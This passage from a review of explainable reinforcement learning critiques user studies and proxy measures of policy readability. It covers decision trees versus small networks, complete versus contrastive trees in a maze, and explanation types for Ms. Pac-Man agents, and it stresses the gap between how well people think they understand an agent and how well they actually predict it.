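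People would probably predict the policy less accurately than these scores suggest, because few readers would apply the program's rules for states that fit several actions or none. Terra and colleagues did not test the explanations on people.

### Measuring readability without people

User studies are slow and expensive, so Kohler and colleagues propose two substitutes. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

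They first "unfold" every policy, rewriting it as a plain Python program that spells out each calculation. Without this step, policies of the same type received almost the same scores even when one had many more parameters than another.

The two measures can rank policies differently. A tree with 1,023 tests in ten levels needs only ten comparisons to choose an action, but reading the whole tree means reading all 1,023 tests. A small network with two inputs, two layers of four units and three actions contains only 47 numbers, but it needs 36 multiplications for every decision. Kohler and colleagues also found that trees were faster to run, but networks were sometimes smaller for a similar number of parameters.

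They also found that no type of policy was best for every task. The best balance of return and readability came from a small network on LunarLander and from a tree on Pong. None of their small policies could solve Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 inputs. The number of inputs was the best predictor of both measures.

To validate the measures, Kohler and colleagues point to earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. But effort for a computer can differ greatly from effort for a person. One of their policies for MountainCar calculates three scores, such as

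0.969 × position − 30.830 × velocity + 0.575,

and takes the action with the highest one. A computer multiplies about as quickly as it compares two numbers, while most people would need a calculator.

The measures also don't account for what the inputs mean. A test on "feature 13" takes as long to run as a test on the gap to the car ahead, but a driver would understand only the second. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge a similar problem with counting leaves, since a larger tree may be easier to read if its inputs are familiar.

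### Complete and contrastive trees in a maze

Studies with people measure at least three outcomes: whether people can predict what a policy will do, whether they can choose the better of two policies, and how much they trust a policy. These don't always rise together. For example, a passenger who correctly predicts that a car will brake too late should trust it less.

Narayanan and colleagues studied prediction in a 20-by-20 maze, where the agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put. The contrastive explanations compared the agent with a second player, Alice, who moves up if her vertical position is below 10, moves down otherwise, and stays put if that move is blocked. Participants had to memorise Alice's policy because some leaves of the contrastive trees gave "same as Alice" instead of an action.

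Both the complete and the contrastive explanations were decision trees that were at least 99% accurate, so errors in the trees could hardly have affected the results. The researchers tested all four combinations of small and large trees, none with more than ten leaves. Participants predicted the agent's action in a marked square once per combination with each type of tree.

Narayanan and colleagues recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who needed more than two tries at the practice questions, so even these fairly small trees were difficult for about 41% of the recruits. The other 51 knew Alice's policy well, and all but one correctly answered a question about it halfway through the contrastive part.

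The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and used response time as the main measure, after subtracting each person's average time. A negative t value in the table means that people were faster with the complete tree:

| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | t value | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | small | −1.99 | 86% | 80% |
| small | large | −3.03 | 83% | 72% |
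| large | small | 0.41 | 84% | 92% |
| large | large | −4.33 | 90% | 80% |

People were significantly faster with complete trees when both trees were large and when only the contrastive tree was large. They also rated small complete trees as significantly easier than contrastive trees of either size. Contrastive trees were not significantly better on any measure, even when they were shorter. Their accuracy was higher in that case, but the gap came from only four answers out of 50. No difference in accuracy was significant, but the study was too small to rule out a real difference of several points.

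Narayanan and colleagues suggest that keeping Alice's policy in mind may take extra effort. Half of their contrastive questions led to a leaf that referred to Alice, and the other half to a leaf that gave an action. Their appendix lists a test of "contrast reference impact" that found no significant difference (p = 0.60). If this test compared response times for the two kinds of question, as its name suggests, then working out Alice's move did not cause the slowdown, though having to keep her policy in mind for every question still might have.

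The results may not apply to people who know the old policy well. Participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes earlier, whereas someone who has driven the same car for years knows how it behaves without having to think. The complete trees were also small enough to fit on a screen. Narayanan and colleagues expect much larger trees to be very hard to understand, which would favour contrastive explanations.

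The task may also have favoured complete trees, because participants only had to predict the agent's action. If they had been asked how the agent differed from Alice, a contrastive tree would have shown the differences directly, while with a complete tree they would have had to compare every branch with her policy.

Contrastive explanations did somewhat better in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026), a study of single decisions by agents that choose actions from goals and plans written by a programmer. In one example, an agent picks up its staff card so that it can get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "Why did you do that?" contains six reasons, while the answer to "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?" contains only two: the agent had its own card, and it prefers to use it.

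The person asking for a contrastive answer supplies the alternative, so there is no second policy to memorise. Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers and that these increased trust and perceived understanding. But a preference for shorter answers doesn't show that people could predict the agent better.

### Following a tree without knowing its features

Qian and colleagues tested one of ReShap's decision trees on 50 people. Participants saw four states from Ms. Pac-Man and worked out which action the tree would choose in each. They then rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The researchers conclude that their method preserves comprehensibility and trust, but they present the results only as charts and don't state the number of correct answers or the average trust rating.

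The questions also don't seem to match the published tree. They give values for features 2, 4 and 12, such as 15,111.683 for feature 12. The tree in the paper's worked example tests three other features, with thresholds no higher than 20.08, so readers can't check the answers against it.

Even perfect answers would show only that people can compare numbers with thresholds, because nobody knows what the features refer to.

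The correct answer in this test was also the tree's action, not the original policy's. To predict the policy, people must read the tree correctly and the tree must match the policy. In the maze study, people read complete trees correctly about 86% of the time when both trees were small. If they did equally well with a tree with 78% fidelity, like one of ReShap's for LunarLander, they would predict the policy correctly about 0.86 × 0.78 = 67% of the time, ignoring mistakes that cancel out.

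### Choosing an agent and trusting it

An explanation can help people choose between agents without helping them predict what either agent will do. For example, the disagreement clips for Frogger helped participants pick the better agent, but they were not asked to predict that agent's next move.

*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tests a choice that is closer to real use. Participants gave an agent feedback, saw explanations of how its behaviour had changed, and decided whether to let it act for them. Each participant saw the agent on the board where they had given the feedback, on a random board, or on a board with a salient contrast. The salient-contrast group delegated most often. It was also the only group in which the agents people delegated to differed significantly in quality from the agents they did not, which suggests that these participants could tell whether their agent was good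 enough.

Ratings alone would not have shown that the salient contrast led to better decisions. Average satisfaction was 4.90 for the salient contrast and 4.98 for the same board, which is not a significant difference. People who had seen the same board gave significantly higher ratings, 5.06 compared with 4.55, when asked whether the explanations showed how their feedback had changed the agent.

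Many evaluations of trust rely on participants' ratings. In *CausalXRL* (2026), participants rated statements such as "I feel I can anticipate the agents' next moves," which received an average of 4.00. This measures how well people think they can predict the agents, and they may be wrong. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) instead counts correct answers to prediction questions and reports ratings separately.

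Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, show how far ratings and performance can diverge. They trained Ms. Pac-Man agents for four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life quickly. They then showed 100 people explanations of single moments and asked which goal the agent was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People rated their understanding from 1 to 5:

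| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People felt they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers based on it were little better than guesses. When they were very confident in those answers, they were right only 20.8% of the time. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

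The forecast had the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. Most of its advantage over guessing came from the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. That was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could identify it from the minus sign alone. The results from Towers and colleagues show that a high rating for understanding is poor evidence that people understand. The study tested only explanations of single moments, so it doesn't rank methods for whole policies.

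A comparison with people who receive no explanation is also important. Winikoff included one and found no clear benefit from explanations, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. The maze study had no such group but didn't need one, because people did far better with every tree than the 20% expected from guessing among five actions. ReShap's trust ratings have no similar baseline, so people might have trusted the agent just as much after only watching it play.
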